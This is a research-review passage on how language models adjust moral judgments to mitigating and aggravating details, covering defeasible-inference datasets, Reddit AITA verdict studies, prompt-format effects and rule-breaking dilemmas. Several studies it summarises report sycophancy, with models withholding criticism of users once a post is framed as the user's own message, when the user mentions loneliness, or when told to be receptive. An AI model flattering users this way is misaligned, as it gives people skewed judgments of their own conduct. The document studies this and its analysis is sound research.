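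Newer models do better than these older ones. Srikanth and Rudinger (2025), in *NLI under the Microscope*, found that GPT-4o classified 92.6% of the sentences in δ-SNLI correctly, compared with the original human score of 83.6%. This score again combines both labels, and δ-SNLI is about pictures, not morality. Because the two labels are about equally common, GPT-4o's accuracy on them could still differ by about 15 percentage points if all the errors fell on one label. For RoBERTa on δ-SOCIAL, the difference could be about 28 points.

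When models wrote the details themselves, people accepted more of their strengtheners than their weakeners across the three parts of δ-NLI. The gap was 17 points for GPT-2 XL and 34 for BART, both models from 2019. The models also wrote some of the same sentences for both labels. Rudinger and colleagues sampled five strengtheners and five weakeners for each norm in δ-SOCIAL, and found at least one identical sentence under both labels for about a third of the norms with GPT-2 and 98% with BART. One model offered "You are trying to save the life of a child" as a strengthener of "It is wrong to kill an animal", although it is an excuse. The generation scores combine approving and condemning conclusions, so they don't establish that the models were worse at inventing excuses.

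Pyatkin and colleagues found a similar pattern among people. They asked raters to judge a situation, read one of ClarifyDelphi's questions, and think of answers that would support or reverse their judgment. The scores were 0.73 for supporting answers and 0.47 for reversing ones. Part of this gap probably comes from the task, since reversing a judgment takes a stronger answer than supporting it. The raters also started from their own judgments, so a supporting answer could be mitigating in one case and aggravating in another.

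The clearest separate scores for recent models come from *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026), a test with no moral content. It contains 900 generated conversations about invented things with names such as "Kitylu" and "Atool". Each conversation sets out general rules and a conclusion, then adds facts one at a time. After each fact, the model judges whether the conclusion holds. In conversations about default rules, which hold unless an exception comes up, it also classifies the fact as strengthening the conclusion, weakening it or having no effect. A program works out the correct answers from the rules, so crowdworkers' habits can't influence the labels, and the made-up words prevent models from relying on prior knowledge.

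Sadhu and colleagues looked at cases where the model had just answered "yes". The next fact either confirmed the conclusion, so the right answer was still "yes", or defeated it. On default rules, GPT-5.1 was right 97.0% of the time after confirming facts and 3.5% of the time after defeating ones. The table gives this gap in percentage points for several models. The last column covers inheritance, in which members of a group share its properties unless a fact blocks them.

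| Model | Default rules | Inheritance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 94 | 25 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67 | 30 |
| Qwen3-32B with extended thinking | 1 | 7 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 9 | 25 |
| Gemma-4-MoE | −1 | 31 |

Sadhu and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but simpler behaviors could produce the same gap. A model that always repeated its previous answer would score 100% after confirming facts and 0% after defeating ones, and so would a model that always said "yes". The comparison doesn't include the reverse case, where a model first answers "no" and then gets evidence for "yes", so it can't distinguish a preference for one answer from a tendency to repeat the previous one. In a moral test, a model that tended to repeat itself would look harsh if its first verdict was "wrong" and lenient if it was "fine". Researchers can separate this tendency from a preference for one verdict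 by starting conversations from both verdicts.

The same experiment shows why classification scores are poor evidence about verdicts. When a fact defeated the conclusion, GPT-5-mini correctly classified it as weakening 95.4% of the time, but gave the right answer about the conclusion only 20.3% of the time. For Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 85.1% and 14.9%. A model could therefore classify nearly every excuse in δ-SOCIAL correctly without any of them changing its judgments of people.

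Even the ability to identify a weakening fact depended on the order of the questions. Gemma-4-31B identified 97.0% of the defeating facts when it first had to say whether the conclusion held, and 26.4% when it first had to say how the fact affected the conclusion. Reversing the order also raised Gemma-4-MoE's gap on default rules from about zero to 26 points. Asking the two questions in separate conversations would prevent one answer from affecting the other.

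*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports the lower of a model's accuracies on "yes" and "no" questions, because a high average can hide a strong preference for one answer. GPT-5.1's two accuracies on default rules average about 50%, which looks like guessing, but the lower one is 3.5%, which shows that the model fails systematically on one type of question.

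### Measuring movement instead of accuracy

In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) came closer to measuring verdicts by asking models for the probability that a conclusion was true, with and without an added sentence. Jhang tested 15 model configurations, including versions of GPT-6.1, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 120 or 240 items from δ-SNLI. In every configuration, the average probability moved in the labeled direction, by 16.1 to 28.9 percentage points.

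This average can't show whether the movement was symmetric. If p₀ is the probability without an added sentence, p₁ the probability with the strengthener and p₂ the probability with the weakener, the average movement is

½ [(p₁ − p₀) + (p₀ − p₂)] = ½ (p₁ − p₂)

The starting probability cancels out of the average movement. If the strengthener leads to 0.96 and the weakener to 0.56, the average movement is 0.20 whether the model started at 0.90 and moved mostly downward or started at 0.62 and moved mostly upward. Jhang also calculates the change separately for strengtheners and weakeners, and a study of symmetry needs those separate figures.

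Limited headroom is also a problem, because an estimate already near the end of the scale can't move much further in that direction. Jhang found that asking for five weighted estimates instead of one made extreme answers less common in all 15 configurations, by 6.5 to 39.1 percentage points. In some configurations it also made the model much less responsive to the added sentence, by up to 13.7 points, so the method may leave more headroom but understate the effect.

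Even the separate figures could not show whether a model moves too much or too little, because δ-NLI labels only whether each sentence strengthens or weakens a hypothesis, not by how much. Jhang makes no claim about how far the probabilities should have moved. The datasets can supply candidate details for a fair test, but researchers would still have to match those details for strength.

### How the materials can create an asymmetry

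Crowdworkers who write many excuses fall into habits, and a model can learn to recognize the habits instead of the reasons. To check for this, Rudinger and colleagues trained a classifier on the added sentences without the norms they were meant to support or undermine. On δ-SOCIAL it scored 71.6%, compared with 51.6% for always guessing the more common label and 86.2% for a classifier that was also given the norm. More than half of the improvement over guessing therefore did not require the norm.

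Some of this is legitimate, because being short of money sounds like an excuse whatever the duty. But a model that responds to wording will look lenient if excuses are easier to recognize from their wording than aggravating facts are, and harsh if the reverse is true. To check for this, researchers can relabel the data as mitigating or aggravating, train a classifier on the sentences alone, and compare its accuracy on the two kinds of detail. They can then retest the model using only details that the classifier gets wrong. Srikanth and Rudinger note that prompted models haven't been trained directly on the dataset, so relying on wording is mainly a concern for models like RoBERTa that have.

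Stock phrases can still affect prompted models. Sadhu and colleagues included negative-sounding facts that came after a conclusion had already failed, so they changed nothing. On default rules, Llama-3.1-70B described 83.9% of them as weakening. A moral equivalent would be adding that the woman who scraped the parked car had found a parking ticket on her own windshield that morning, which sounds like the start of an excuse but explains nothing. A model that reacts to such phrases will look lenient if the mitigating details contain more of them, and harsh if the aggravating details do. Researchers can detect this by adding decoy sentences that use the same phrases but have no bearing on the act.

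The instructions to crowdworkers may also have made one kind of detail stronger. Workers had to write an exception for "unless", which can overturn a norm, but for "especially if" they only had to add support to a norm that most readers already accept. For example, saving a life may make a lie acceptable, while lying for money is still "wrong". Excuses are therefore likely to be stronger than aggravating facts when a norm condemns an act, so a fair model will look lenient on those norms and harsh on norms that approve of an act. Researchers could use the raters' five-point scores to help match details by strength, since the plain labels don't distinguish a slight effect from a large one.

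Errors in the labels can have the opposite effect. In δ-SOCIAL, raters confirmed 90.1% of the intended strengtheners but only 84.6% of the intended weakeners. A model that agreed perfectly with the raters would score 5.5 points lower on weakeners than on strengtheners. Jhang also checked 20 δ-SNLI items without seeing the labels and agreed with 17 of them.

Whether this makes a model look harsh or lenient depends on the mix of norms. Let k be the share of norms that condemn the act, counting "should" norms as condemning its omission. Let s be the accuracy on strengtheners and w the accuracy on weakeners, and assume that both are the same for every norm. The apparent advantage for aggravating details is then

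(2k − 1) × (s − w)

If 80% of the norms condemn the act, the raters' agreement rates alone give aggravating details an advantage of 0.6 × 5.5, or 3.3 points. Mitigating details have the same advantage if 80% of the norms approve of the act, and the difference disappears with an even mix. Rudinger and colleagues don't report how many norms of each kind δ-SOCIAL contains, so a small asymmetry in results on the whole dataset is weak evidence that a model treats the two kinds of detail differently.

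The best control is to report results for approving and condemning norms separately. If a model is more responsive to excuses, it should do better on weakeners of "It is wrong to lie" and on strengtheners of "It is okay to lie". If it is just better at strengtheners in general, it will appear lenient on approving norms and harsh on condemning ones.

Length is easier to control. An excuse often takes longer to explain than a bad motive, which may need only three words. A longer detail can influence a model simply because it contains more information, so whichever kind is longer could appear more powerful. Rudinger and colleagues give no lengths by label for δ-NLI, and Rao and colleagues give an overall average of 11.7 words. In Rao and colleagues' example about flaking out on someone, the aggravating context has 20 words and the mitigating one has 16. Researchers can compare details of equal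 length, or pad the shorter one with neutral information and see whether the difference in their effects shrinks.

### Contexts written by machines

δ-Rules-of-Thumb avoids the crowdworkers' habits but may introduce a model's. Rao and colleagues first asked GPT-3 for situations that made each action more ethical or more unethical. A smaller model learned from the results and wrote many more. A classifier trained on human ratings then removed contexts that seemed invalid, and another filter removed near-duplicates.

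The process called for equal numbers of mitigating and aggravating contexts, but the final dataset has 266,000 mitigating and 312,000 aggravating. The filters must therefore have removed more of the mitigating ones. A fair model tested on what remained would look lenient if the filters kept only the most obvious excuses, or harsh if they were more likely to keep obvious aggravating facts. We can't tell which happened from the totals alone.

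Raters found 84.2% of the mitigating contexts and 87.6% of the aggravating ones valid, but they checked only about 1,000 contexts, so this difference could easily be due to chance. Among the valid contexts, they judged that 79% of the mitigating ones and 80% of the aggravating ones had a significant effect. This is some evidence that the two kinds are similarly strong, although a scale with only two levels could miss a considerable difference.

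The remaining errors include irrelevant contexts, such as staying up all night "while in a relationship", and contexts that have the opposite of their intended effect. If such errors are more common among mitigating contexts, a model that correctly leaves its judgment unchanged will look harsh. To check, researchers can ask people to rate the contexts without seeing the intended labels, then repeat the test with human-written details about the same actions. Using several models to write the contexts would also help show whether a result depends on one model's style.

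### Changing the wording and separating the facts

A result could also depend on one particular phrasing. Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, measured this with 1,835 human-written paraphrases of 250 sentences from δ-SOCIAL. If θ is the share of an item's paraphrases that a model classifies correctly, the probability that two of them are both right or both wrong is

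θ² + (1 − θ)²

The average over all items is the model's paraphrase consistency. Two models that are both 80% accurate can differ in consistency. If a model gets 80% of the paraphrases right for every item, wording affects whether it answers correctly, and its consistency is 68%. If it gets every paraphrase right for 80% of the items and every paraphrase wrong for the rest, wording makes no difference, and its consistency is 100%.

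On δ-SOCIAL, RoBERTa was 87.8% accurate and 91.9% consistent, so rewording a sentence changed whether the model was right in about one pair in twelve. An early version of GPT-3 was almost as consistent (90.9%) but only 53.0% accurate. A model can be very consistent by giving nearly everything the same label, which is another reason to report results for each label separately.

Moral details need particular care in paraphrasing. Srikanth and colleagues described a person who is "too lazy to get out of bed" for a job interview. They accepted a paraphrase about lacking the motivation to leave a comfortable bed, but rejected one about feeling sick because it would have turned an aggravating detail into an excuse. Even the accepted version sounds a little kinder than "lazy". If researchers soften aggravating details but leave excuses intact, a model that treats both evenly will look lenient. Researchers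 should write several paraphrases of each detail, have people confirm that each is as strong as the original, and compare the gap between the model's responses to mitigating and aggravating details with the variation among paraphrases.

Recent models also respond to how a fact is introduced. Jhang presented the same sentences after either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". The second wording reliably reduced the average movement in 13 of the 15 configurations, by 2.0 to 8.9 points. If a test presents an excuse as the woman's own account but the furtive glance as a plain fact, the model could therefore look harsh merely because it gives less weight to hearsay. Swapping the introductions would show how much of the gap they explain.

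A final difficulty is that one sentence can affect parts of a conclusion in different ways. Srikanth and Rudinger studied this by breaking the conclusions in δ-SNLI into simple claims called atoms. One conclusion is that a man is trying to finish his sculpture for a church. Learning that he has just struck the granite for the first time makes it less likely that he is trying to finish and more likely that he is working on a sculpture, but does not change how likely it is to be for a church. Srikanth and Rudinger rated each effect from −2 to +2 and called the claim with the strongest effect in the labeled direction the critical atom.

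GPT-4o classified 92.6% of whole examples correctly but only 77.2% of the atoms. When it was wrong about a critical atom, it still labeled the whole example correctly 75.5% of the time. So a correct label is weak evidence that the model understood why the added sentence mattered.

Moral details can have mixed effects in the same way. Rao and colleagues list "someone who is in a vulnerable financial situation" as an error for a context meant to make offering money less acceptable, because need makes the offer kinder. But need also makes a person easier to exploit. If aggravating details have mixed effects more often than excuses do, a fair model's judgments will shift less in response to them, and the model will look lenient. Raters could separately score what each detail implies about the harm, the person's intent, their reasons and whether they could have acted differently. Researchers could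 then compare only the details whose effects all point the same way.

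## Which way do verdicts on everyday conflicts move?

Most items in the defeasible inference datasets are a sentence or two long, but people who ask a chatbot about a quarrel often write several paragraphs, told from their own side. Researchers study judgments of such accounts using posts from the Reddit forum AITA. Adding a sentence that blames the narrator flips verdicts about as often as adding one that clears the narrator, although both kinds of sentence tend to increase blame. Changing the format of the question has a larger effect and mostly makes verdicts more lenient.

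### How the forum assigns blame

Someone posts an account of a conflict, and readers comment with one of five labels. "You're the asshole" (YTA) means the narrator is at fault, "not the asshole" (NTA) means the other party is, "everyone sucks here" means both are, and "no assholes here" means neither is. "Info" is a request for more detail. The label in the comment with the highest score (upvotes minus downvotes) becomes the official verdict. Researchers often reduce the labels to two. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026), for example, counts the narrator as at fault under YTA and "everyone sucks here" and not at fault under NTA and "no assholes here."

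The forum suits this research because it pairs detailed accounts of real disputes with simple verdicts, and its comments show how far readers agree. Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026) add in *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution* that few other sources offer enough two-person conflicts with clear verdicts.

Still, the official verdict is only one crowd's opinion. For *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to judge posts whose top comment had blamed the narrator. Even when a model's response had also blamed the narrator, 27% of the time participants thought the narrator was not in the wrong.

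The verdicts are also lopsided. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, collected 10,826 posts and asked seven models to choose among the five labels. These are the shares of posts that received the two main ones:

| Judge | Not the asshole | You're the asshole |
|---|---|---|
| Redditors | 76.4% | 17.0% |
| GPT-4 | 75.0% | 12.7% |
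| GPT-3.5 | 55.3% | 31.3% |
| Claude Haiku | 86.9% | 8.3% |
| PaLM 2 Bison | 88.1% | 7.3% |
| Gemma 7B | 60.8% | 14.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 7.6% | 6.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.0% | 79.2% |

Sachdeva and van Nuenen suggest that the forum's verdicts favor narrators partly because people who feel wronged are more likely to post than people who have plainly behaved badly. The models' differences are harder to explain, but Mistral seems to have treated "asshole" as a real insult. Its responses often addressed whether anyone deserved to be called one, whereas forum members use the word to mean "at fault".

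GPT-4's totals look much like the Redditors', but it often disagreed with them about individual posts. Its agreement with them was 0.34 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.85 between its own verdicts when it judged the same posts again.

Flip rates depend on these starting points. Even if both models responded to every detail the same way, PaLM 2 would look harsh because it had already cleared most narrators, and Llama 2 would look lenient because it had already blamed most of them.

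More recent models have similar starting points. Sharma and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini and three open models on 11,270 posts, rewriting each to vary the genders of the narrator and the other party. The models cleared the narrator in 75% to 96% of cases. The most lenient, a version of DeepSeek R1, changed its verdict in only 6.3% of comparisons. Sharma and colleagues attribute this partly to the model clearing the narrator so often that its verdicts had little room to change.

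Measuring changes in odds reduces this problem. Making the other party a woman multiplied the odds of blaming the narrator by 2.7 to 9.2, depending on the model, while making the narrator a woman reduced them by 9% to 52%. These results show that a change can push verdicts strongly toward blame even when most start out lenient, but they don't measure symmetry, because gender is neither a mitigating nor an aggravating detail.

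### Adding a sentence to the story

The most direct evidence comes from van Nuenen and Sachdeva, whose study of 2,939 posts supplied examples of starting verdicts and noise floors earlier. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to make 11 edited versions of each post. Four other models, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B, then judged the edited posts, giving 129,156 judgments in all. Six of the edits added a short cue about who was to blame. Three cues were meant to blame the narrator and three to clear them:

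| Subject of the cue | Blaming cue | Verdicts flipped | Clearing cue | Verdicts flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The narrator's own view | "I feel like I messed up here" | 10.5% | "I don't think I did anything wrong here" | 11.0% |
| Other people's view | Most people say I overreacted | 11.6% | Everyone says I did the right thing | 9.1% |
| Past behavior | I have reacted this way before | 12.1% | They have done this before | 10.6% |

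On average, blaming cues flipped 11.4% of verdicts and clearing cues flipped 10.2%. That is nearly symmetric, but both figures are close to the models' average noise floor of 8.3%, which is the share of posts on which three identical runs did not all agree. The floor is a rough comparison because it overstates how many flips chance alone would produce. When only two of the three runs agree, a new run would probably match those two.

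A better comparison is the edit that added an irrelevant sentence, such as a remark about the weather, and flipped 8.1% of verdicts. Beyond that, the blaming cues flipped roughly an extra 3.3% of verdicts and the clearing cues an extra 2.1%, so both effects were small, with the blaming cues somewhat stronger.

An irrelevant passage can affect verdicts more than this if it is emotional. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4.1 and three small open models short stories about things like a foul smell before asking them to judge AITA posts. The probability of a given verdict changed by as much as 28 percentage points on average, but the direction varied by model. An irrelevant sentence about the weather may therefore be too mild a control for a cue that expresses guilt.

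### Clearing cues often increased blame

A flip rate counts every change of label, including changes in the opposite direction from the one the cue was meant to produce. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also counted the flips that crossed the line between blaming the narrator, alone or with others, and not blaming them:

| Added cue | Moved to blame | Moved to exoneration |
|---|---|---|
| Blaming | 1,931 | 601 |
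| Clearing | 1,404 | 938 |

Blaming and clearing cues flipped verdicts at similar rates, but about three-quarters of the changes after a blaming cue went in the intended direction, compared with only 40% after a clearing cue. Overall, the clearing cues left narrators slightly worse off.

The asymmetry arises partly because most of the original verdicts cleared the narrator, so more verdicts could move to blame than to exoneration. Each kind of cue produced about 35,200 judgments, and at least 55.6% of the original verdicts blamed only the other party. So at most 9.9% of the verdicts that could move to blame did so after a blaming cue, and at least 6.0% of those that could move to exoneration did so after a clearing cue. The two rates would be equal if the narrator was originally to blame in about a third of cases.

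However, the skew can't easily explain why clearing cues increased blame on balance. Trivial edits to the same posts, with the same starting verdicts, produced changes that Van Nuenen and Sachdeva describe as largely symmetric. Something about the clearing cues themselves probably counted against narrators.

Self-justification most clearly moved verdicts against narrators. When they said that they had done nothing wrong, the share of verdicts blaming them alone rose by 1.9 percentage points. In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's request for caffeinated tea because caffeine often gave her severe anxiety. Three models originally blamed nobody and the fourth blamed the girlfriend. After the edit replaced his closing question about whether he was the asshole with a statement that he didn't think he had done anything wrong, three of the four blamed him, and Claude 3.7 called him "paternalistic".

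Distrust of self-serving statements could justify giving this cue little weight, as with the excuses and admissions discussed at the start, but it doesn't by itself justify more blame than if the narrator had said nothing. More blame would be justified only if the statement revealed something new, such as a lack of remorse or an unwillingness to consider the girlfriend's feelings. A reader could reasonably infer either in some of these conflicts.

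The editing method may also have caused part of the effect. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva instructed Gemini to remove or replace any sentence that contradicted the new cue. In one of their examples, Gemini deleted "I felt bad for blowing up" and added a claim that the response was justified. This made the narrator more defensive and less remorseful, so the extra blame could come from the missing remorse. To separate these effects, researchers would need one version that only adds the defense and another that only deletes the remorse.

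Reported criticism from other people had the largest effect of the six cues, raising narrator blame by 4.3 points. The reason is again unclear. Models may treat the criticism as evidence, since one partner is more likely to have overreacted if most people who know the couple think so. But they could also copy other people's answer without using it as evidence about the conflict.

Few of the cues are the kind of mitigating or aggravating detail that would best test symmetry. None of the clearing cues presents the act as accidental, forced by someone else, or done for a good reason. The admission of repeated behavior is a real aggravating detail, and its counterpart, the other party's repeated bad behavior, could count as provocation. The remaining four cues are opinions about who was right.

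The pairs aren't matched in strength either. A narrator's admission of having done this before is about the person being judged, while a complaint about the other party's past doesn't change what the narrator did. The results are good evidence about how models respond to narrators who accuse or defend themselves, but only weak evidence about how they weigh excuses that change the facts.

### Changing the question instead of the story

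Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also rewrote each post from a different point of view while trying to preserve its facts. A first-person version removed references to the forum and ended with a question such as "Am I at fault?", and a third-person version called the narrator "the main person". The first-person version flipped 21.3% of verdicts and the third-person version flipped 27.3%, far more than any of the cues did. In about 38% of the conflicts, the verdict stayed the same through the trivial edits but flipped after a change in point of view.

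These flips also leaned toward blame, by 1,852 to 1,254, though the main trend was away from blaming one party and toward blaming both or neither. Point of view may not be the only cause, because the models received different instructions and labels with each version, such as "Main_At_Fault" instead of "YTA" in the third-person version.

To test format more directly, the researchers selected 1,200 original and edited texts and changed only how they asked for a judgment. The standard format required a label and then an explanation. One alternative put the explanation first, and another moved the instructions to the system message, which developers use to set up a model's behavior. The last gave the model only the post, without instructions or a list of labels. This is probably closest to how people use a chatbot, although most posts still contain the narrator's question about who was at fault.

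On 100 unedited posts, asking for the explanation first changed 22.8% of verdicts, moving the instructions changed 22.5%, and sending only the post changed 55.0%. Moving the instructions changed 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts but only 11% of Claude 3.7's. Extended thinking, in which a model reasons at length before answering, made Claude 3.7's verdicts only slightly more consistent. The share of texts that received the same verdict in all three formats with labels was 67.8% without extended thinking and 69.2% with it.

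These changes strongly favored the narrator, unlike the added cues. Across the three alternatives, 1,715 verdicts moved from blame to exoneration and 395 moved the other way. When the models received only the post, the counts were 775 and 100. The other two alternatives, which still required a label, accounted for the remaining 940 and 295, so about half of the net shift toward exoneration came from removing the labels.

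Skewed starting verdicts can't explain a lean this large. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva chose equal numbers of texts that GPT-4.1 had given each of the four main verdicts, so roughly half began with the narrator judged at fault. That is a far larger share than on the forum, so the size of the shift may not carry over to ordinary posts.

Direct blame fell especially sharply. The models found the narrator alone at fault in 38.2% of cases in the standard format, but in 9.2% when they received just the post. They gave no verdict in about a fifth of the open-ended replies to unedited posts.

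Some of this fall may come from how the researchers classified the open-ended replies, which they did with a model, GPT-4.1-mini. In a check that deliberately included many ambiguous replies, the model labeled 40% as having no verdict, while two human readers gave that label to only 15% to 19%. The model may have classified gentle criticism as neutral advice. But even if every reply labeled as having no verdict had actually blamed the narrator alone, the share blaming the narrator alone would have been about 30% instead of 9.2%, still below 38.2%.

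The classifier was more reliable on the simpler question of whether a reply blamed the narrator at all. The counts of 775 and 100 depend on that question and appear to leave out replies without a verdict. These checks suggest that the shift toward leniency is real but smaller than the fourfold fall implies.

### How verdicts can be steady in one test and lenient in another

Adding a cue tests how the model responds to different information about the conflict. Changing the format tests something else, because it can change how strong the evidence must be before the model criticizes someone, or whether the model gives a verdict at all.

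Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.70 that a narrator is at fault. When it must choose a label, it blames anyone above 0.50, but in ordinary conversation it criticizes only people above 0.85. A blaming cue that multiplies the odds by 1.5 raises the probability to 0.78, and an equally strong clearing cue that divides them by 1.5 lowers it to 0.61. Neither cue changes the verdict in either format. In all three versions of the story, the model blames the narrator when it must choose a label but doesn't criticize them in conversation. It is therefore much more lenient in conversation even though it weighs the two cues symmetrically.

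If format mainly changes the threshold, its effect should be about the same whichever cue the story contains. A result from Van Nuenen and Sachdeva fits this prediction. Agreement between the open-ended and labeled formats was 27.5 to 37.2 percentage points lower than agreement among the labeled formats, depending on the edit, and the differences between edits could be due to chance (p = 0.19). But with only 100 texts per edit, the test could have missed a moderate difference between blaming and clearing cues.

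The threshold model also predicts that users will rarely see an excuse change a chatbot's answer, because a chatbot that seldom criticizes the user has little criticism to remove. An aggravating fact could still change the answer, but only if it were strong enough to pass the higher threshold. A user could therefore mistake a chatbot that ignores mild aggravating facts in conversation for one that never notices them.

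The evidence doesn't establish that a threshold is the cause. A request for a verdict may lead a model to look for faults it would otherwise miss, which would change its judgment and not just what it says. Researchers could test this by asking for a probability of fault after an open-ended reply and comparing it with the probability the model gives when asked directly. If the two match, the open-ended reply left out a judgment the model would give on request.

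### Do newer models do the same?

The four models in the main study date from 2024 and early 2025. None of the later studies described here repeats the six cues, so it is unclear whether newer models still give harsher verdicts when people justify themselves, although there is better evidence on format.

Li, Menon and colleagues (*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 200 AITA posts. They first asked each model to evaluate "the narrator", using five versions of the request and taking the majority verdict. Then they sent the same post as a user's message, with no request. Between 27.7% and 46.3% of the judgments that the narrator was wrong disappeared in the second condition.

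The models rarely changed a verdict from no fault to fault. GPT-5 first found the narrator at fault in 143 posts and no longer did in 58 of them. It made the opposite change in 2 of the other 57 posts. Claude stopped finding fault in 52 of 188 posts and never made the opposite change, but it had first cleared the narrator in only 12 posts, too few to show much about how often it would become harsher.

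This resembles the earlier format effect, with two complications. Li and colleagues sorted replies by whether they implied that the user had done wrong, so a reply that didn't address the question counted the same as open support. Their second condition also made two changes at once, removing the request for an evaluation and making the narrator the person the model was talking to.

Isley and colleagues tested the narrator's role more directly in newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. They gave each model one version of a conflict in the user's own words and another in a neutral third-person form. A post scored 1 if the model found more fault in the third-person version, 0 if it found less, and 0.5 if it found the same amount. The average score is therefore

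0.5 + ½ × (share with more fault − share with less fault)

The three models scored between 0.47 and 0.50, so they were no easier on users than on strangers, and perhaps slightly harder. Llama 4 Scout, an open model, scored 0.56, so the share of posts on which it was easier on the user was 12 percentage points larger than the share on which it was harder.

These results suggest that much of the leniency Li and colleagues found came from removing the request to evaluate, rather than from whose story it was. The comparison is indirect, since the two studies used different models. Isley and colleagues also used only posts whose top comment blamed the narrator, so there was less room for blame to increase in the third-person version. A score near 0.5 shows that harsher and milder shifts were balanced, but it doesn't show that verdicts were stable. A model that became harsher on a quarter of posts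 and milder on another quarter would also score 0.5.

Instructions about tone can still shift the newer models' verdicts. When Isley and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 5 to be more receptive to the user's perspective, its score rose from 0.47 to 0.56, and Gemini's rose from 0.49 to 0.54. Having the models write their normal reply, including the verdict, before revising its tone largely prevented this change, with scores of 0.48 for Claude and 0.50 for Gemini.

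Unrelated information about the user can have a similar effect. Li and colleagues told the models that the user had recently experienced one of seven feelings, including loneliness, distress and joy. Loneliness increased the share of withheld criticism by an average of 12.9 percentage points and joy by 7.8. Loneliness might weakly excuse some behavior, but joy would not, so the models can't simply have been treating these feelings as mitigating details.

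## What happens in controlled moral scenarios?

Short invented scenarios make it easier to isolate the effect of one detail than AITA posts, which contain dozens of other facts that could change what the detail means. Models respond to most of the details researchers have tested this way, but they don't consistently lean toward mercy or blame. Unpleasant distractions have more effect than pleasant ones, while good deeds in a person's past have more effect than bad ones. None of these experiments matched opposing details for moral strength, so the materials could explain much of the difference.

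### Context that favors breaking a rule

*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* introduced Contextual MoralChoice, a set of 302 dilemmas in which one of two actions breaks a common moral rule, such as "Do not kill" or "Do not deceive". In one dilemma, a criminal gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. GPT-4o rewrote the dilemmas with up to three kinds of added context, and the researchers checked the results by hand:

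- Consequentialist context spells out the good that breaking the rule would do. Killing the leader could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes.
- Emotional context describes the suffering that breaking the rule would relieve, such as the hostages' screams on a recording.
- Relational context replaces strangers with people close to the decision-maker. The hostages become your family.

The researchers measured the effect of each context as a preference shift:

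preference shift = P(breaking the rule with the context) − P(breaking the rule without it)

This is the raw change in probability. Each probability came from 60 answers, spread over three wordings of the question and both orders of the two actions. Averaging the answers reduces random variation and the effect of any preference for whichever option comes first.

Nearly all of the 22 models, which ranged from Llama 2 to GPT-5.1, became more likely to break the rule when given context, most of them by 5 to 15 points. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, the share choosing the forbidden action also rose, by 8.3 points with consequentialist context, 10.5 with emotional context and 12.2 with relational context. Most models responded most strongly to consequentialist context instead, though the survey's margins of error are too wide to be sure of the order among people.

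A model's agreement with people on plain dilemmas may not show whether it responds to added details as they do. GPT-4o Mini agreed with the survey on 65% of the plain dilemmas, while a small open model called OpenHermes 2.5 agreed on only 35%. But OpenHermes matched people more closely on which dilemmas were most affected by consequentialist and emotional context. This comparison is rough because it covers only 20 dilemmas.

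The response also differed by developer. These averages cover the 108 dilemmas that have all three kinds of context, with shifts in percentage points:

| Developer | Probability of breaking the rule at the start | Consequentialist | Emotional | Relational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 29.2% | +10.1 | +8.2 | +6.7 |
| Anthropic | 33.5% | +7.7 | +7.2 | +5.8 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 36.3% | +12.9 | +5.8 | +3.1 |
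| Mistral | 42.7% | +13.0 | +6.9 | +4.5 |
| Meta | 46.5% | +8.4 | +4.0 | +4.9 |
| DeepSeek | 46.7% | +9.5 | +6.9 | +7.2 |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were the least willing to break a rule at the start. Their newer models also shifted less than their older ones, whereas newer open models, such as those from Meta and DeepSeek, shifted more. Each row averages only three or four models, so one unusual model can change the average considerably.

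The ranking depends partly on the measure. Consequentialist context moved OpenAI's models further than Meta's in percentage points, but OpenAI's models moved 14% of the distance they could still move, compared with 16% for Meta's. In log-odds, OpenAI's models again moved further (0.45 versus 0.34). The preference shift doesn't adjust for how far a model could still move, but readers can make a rough correction, as here, from the published starting probabilities.

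### The comparison that is missing

All three kinds of context in Contextual MoralChoice favor breaking the rule, so the experiment can't show whether models respond symmetrically. For example, a model's probability of killing the gang leader might rise from 0.30 to 0.40 when the hostages are your family. A test of the opposite direction would keep the hostages as strangers and make the gang leader your brother. If that detail is equally strong, a symmetric model should fall from 0.30 to about 0.22, which is the same change in log-odds. A model that stayed at 0.30 would respond only to reasons for breaking the rule, and a model that fell to 0.10 would respond more strongly to reasons for keeping it.

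The forced choice also makes the models' answers harder to interpret. The hostages' screams make killing the leader easier to excuse, but they also make refusing look more callous. A model that shifts toward killing could therefore be judging the killing more leniently or the refusal more harshly. Asking models to rate each action separately would distinguish the two.

The study also has no control that adds an irrelevant sentence, so random variation could account for some of the rise in models that start below 0.50. It can't explain the whole effect, because randomness alone would leave the average of a model starting at 0.50 unchanged. The researchers fitted lines relating each model's starting probability to its probability with context, and these lines imply that such a model would rise by about 10 points with consequentialist context and about 5 with emotional or relational context.

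The researchers also did not match the contexts for strength. Consequentialist and emotional versions are 10 to 12 words longer than the originals on average, while relational versions are only one or two words longer. This difference in length might be one reason most models responded least to relationships, although people responded to them at least as strongly as to the other contexts.

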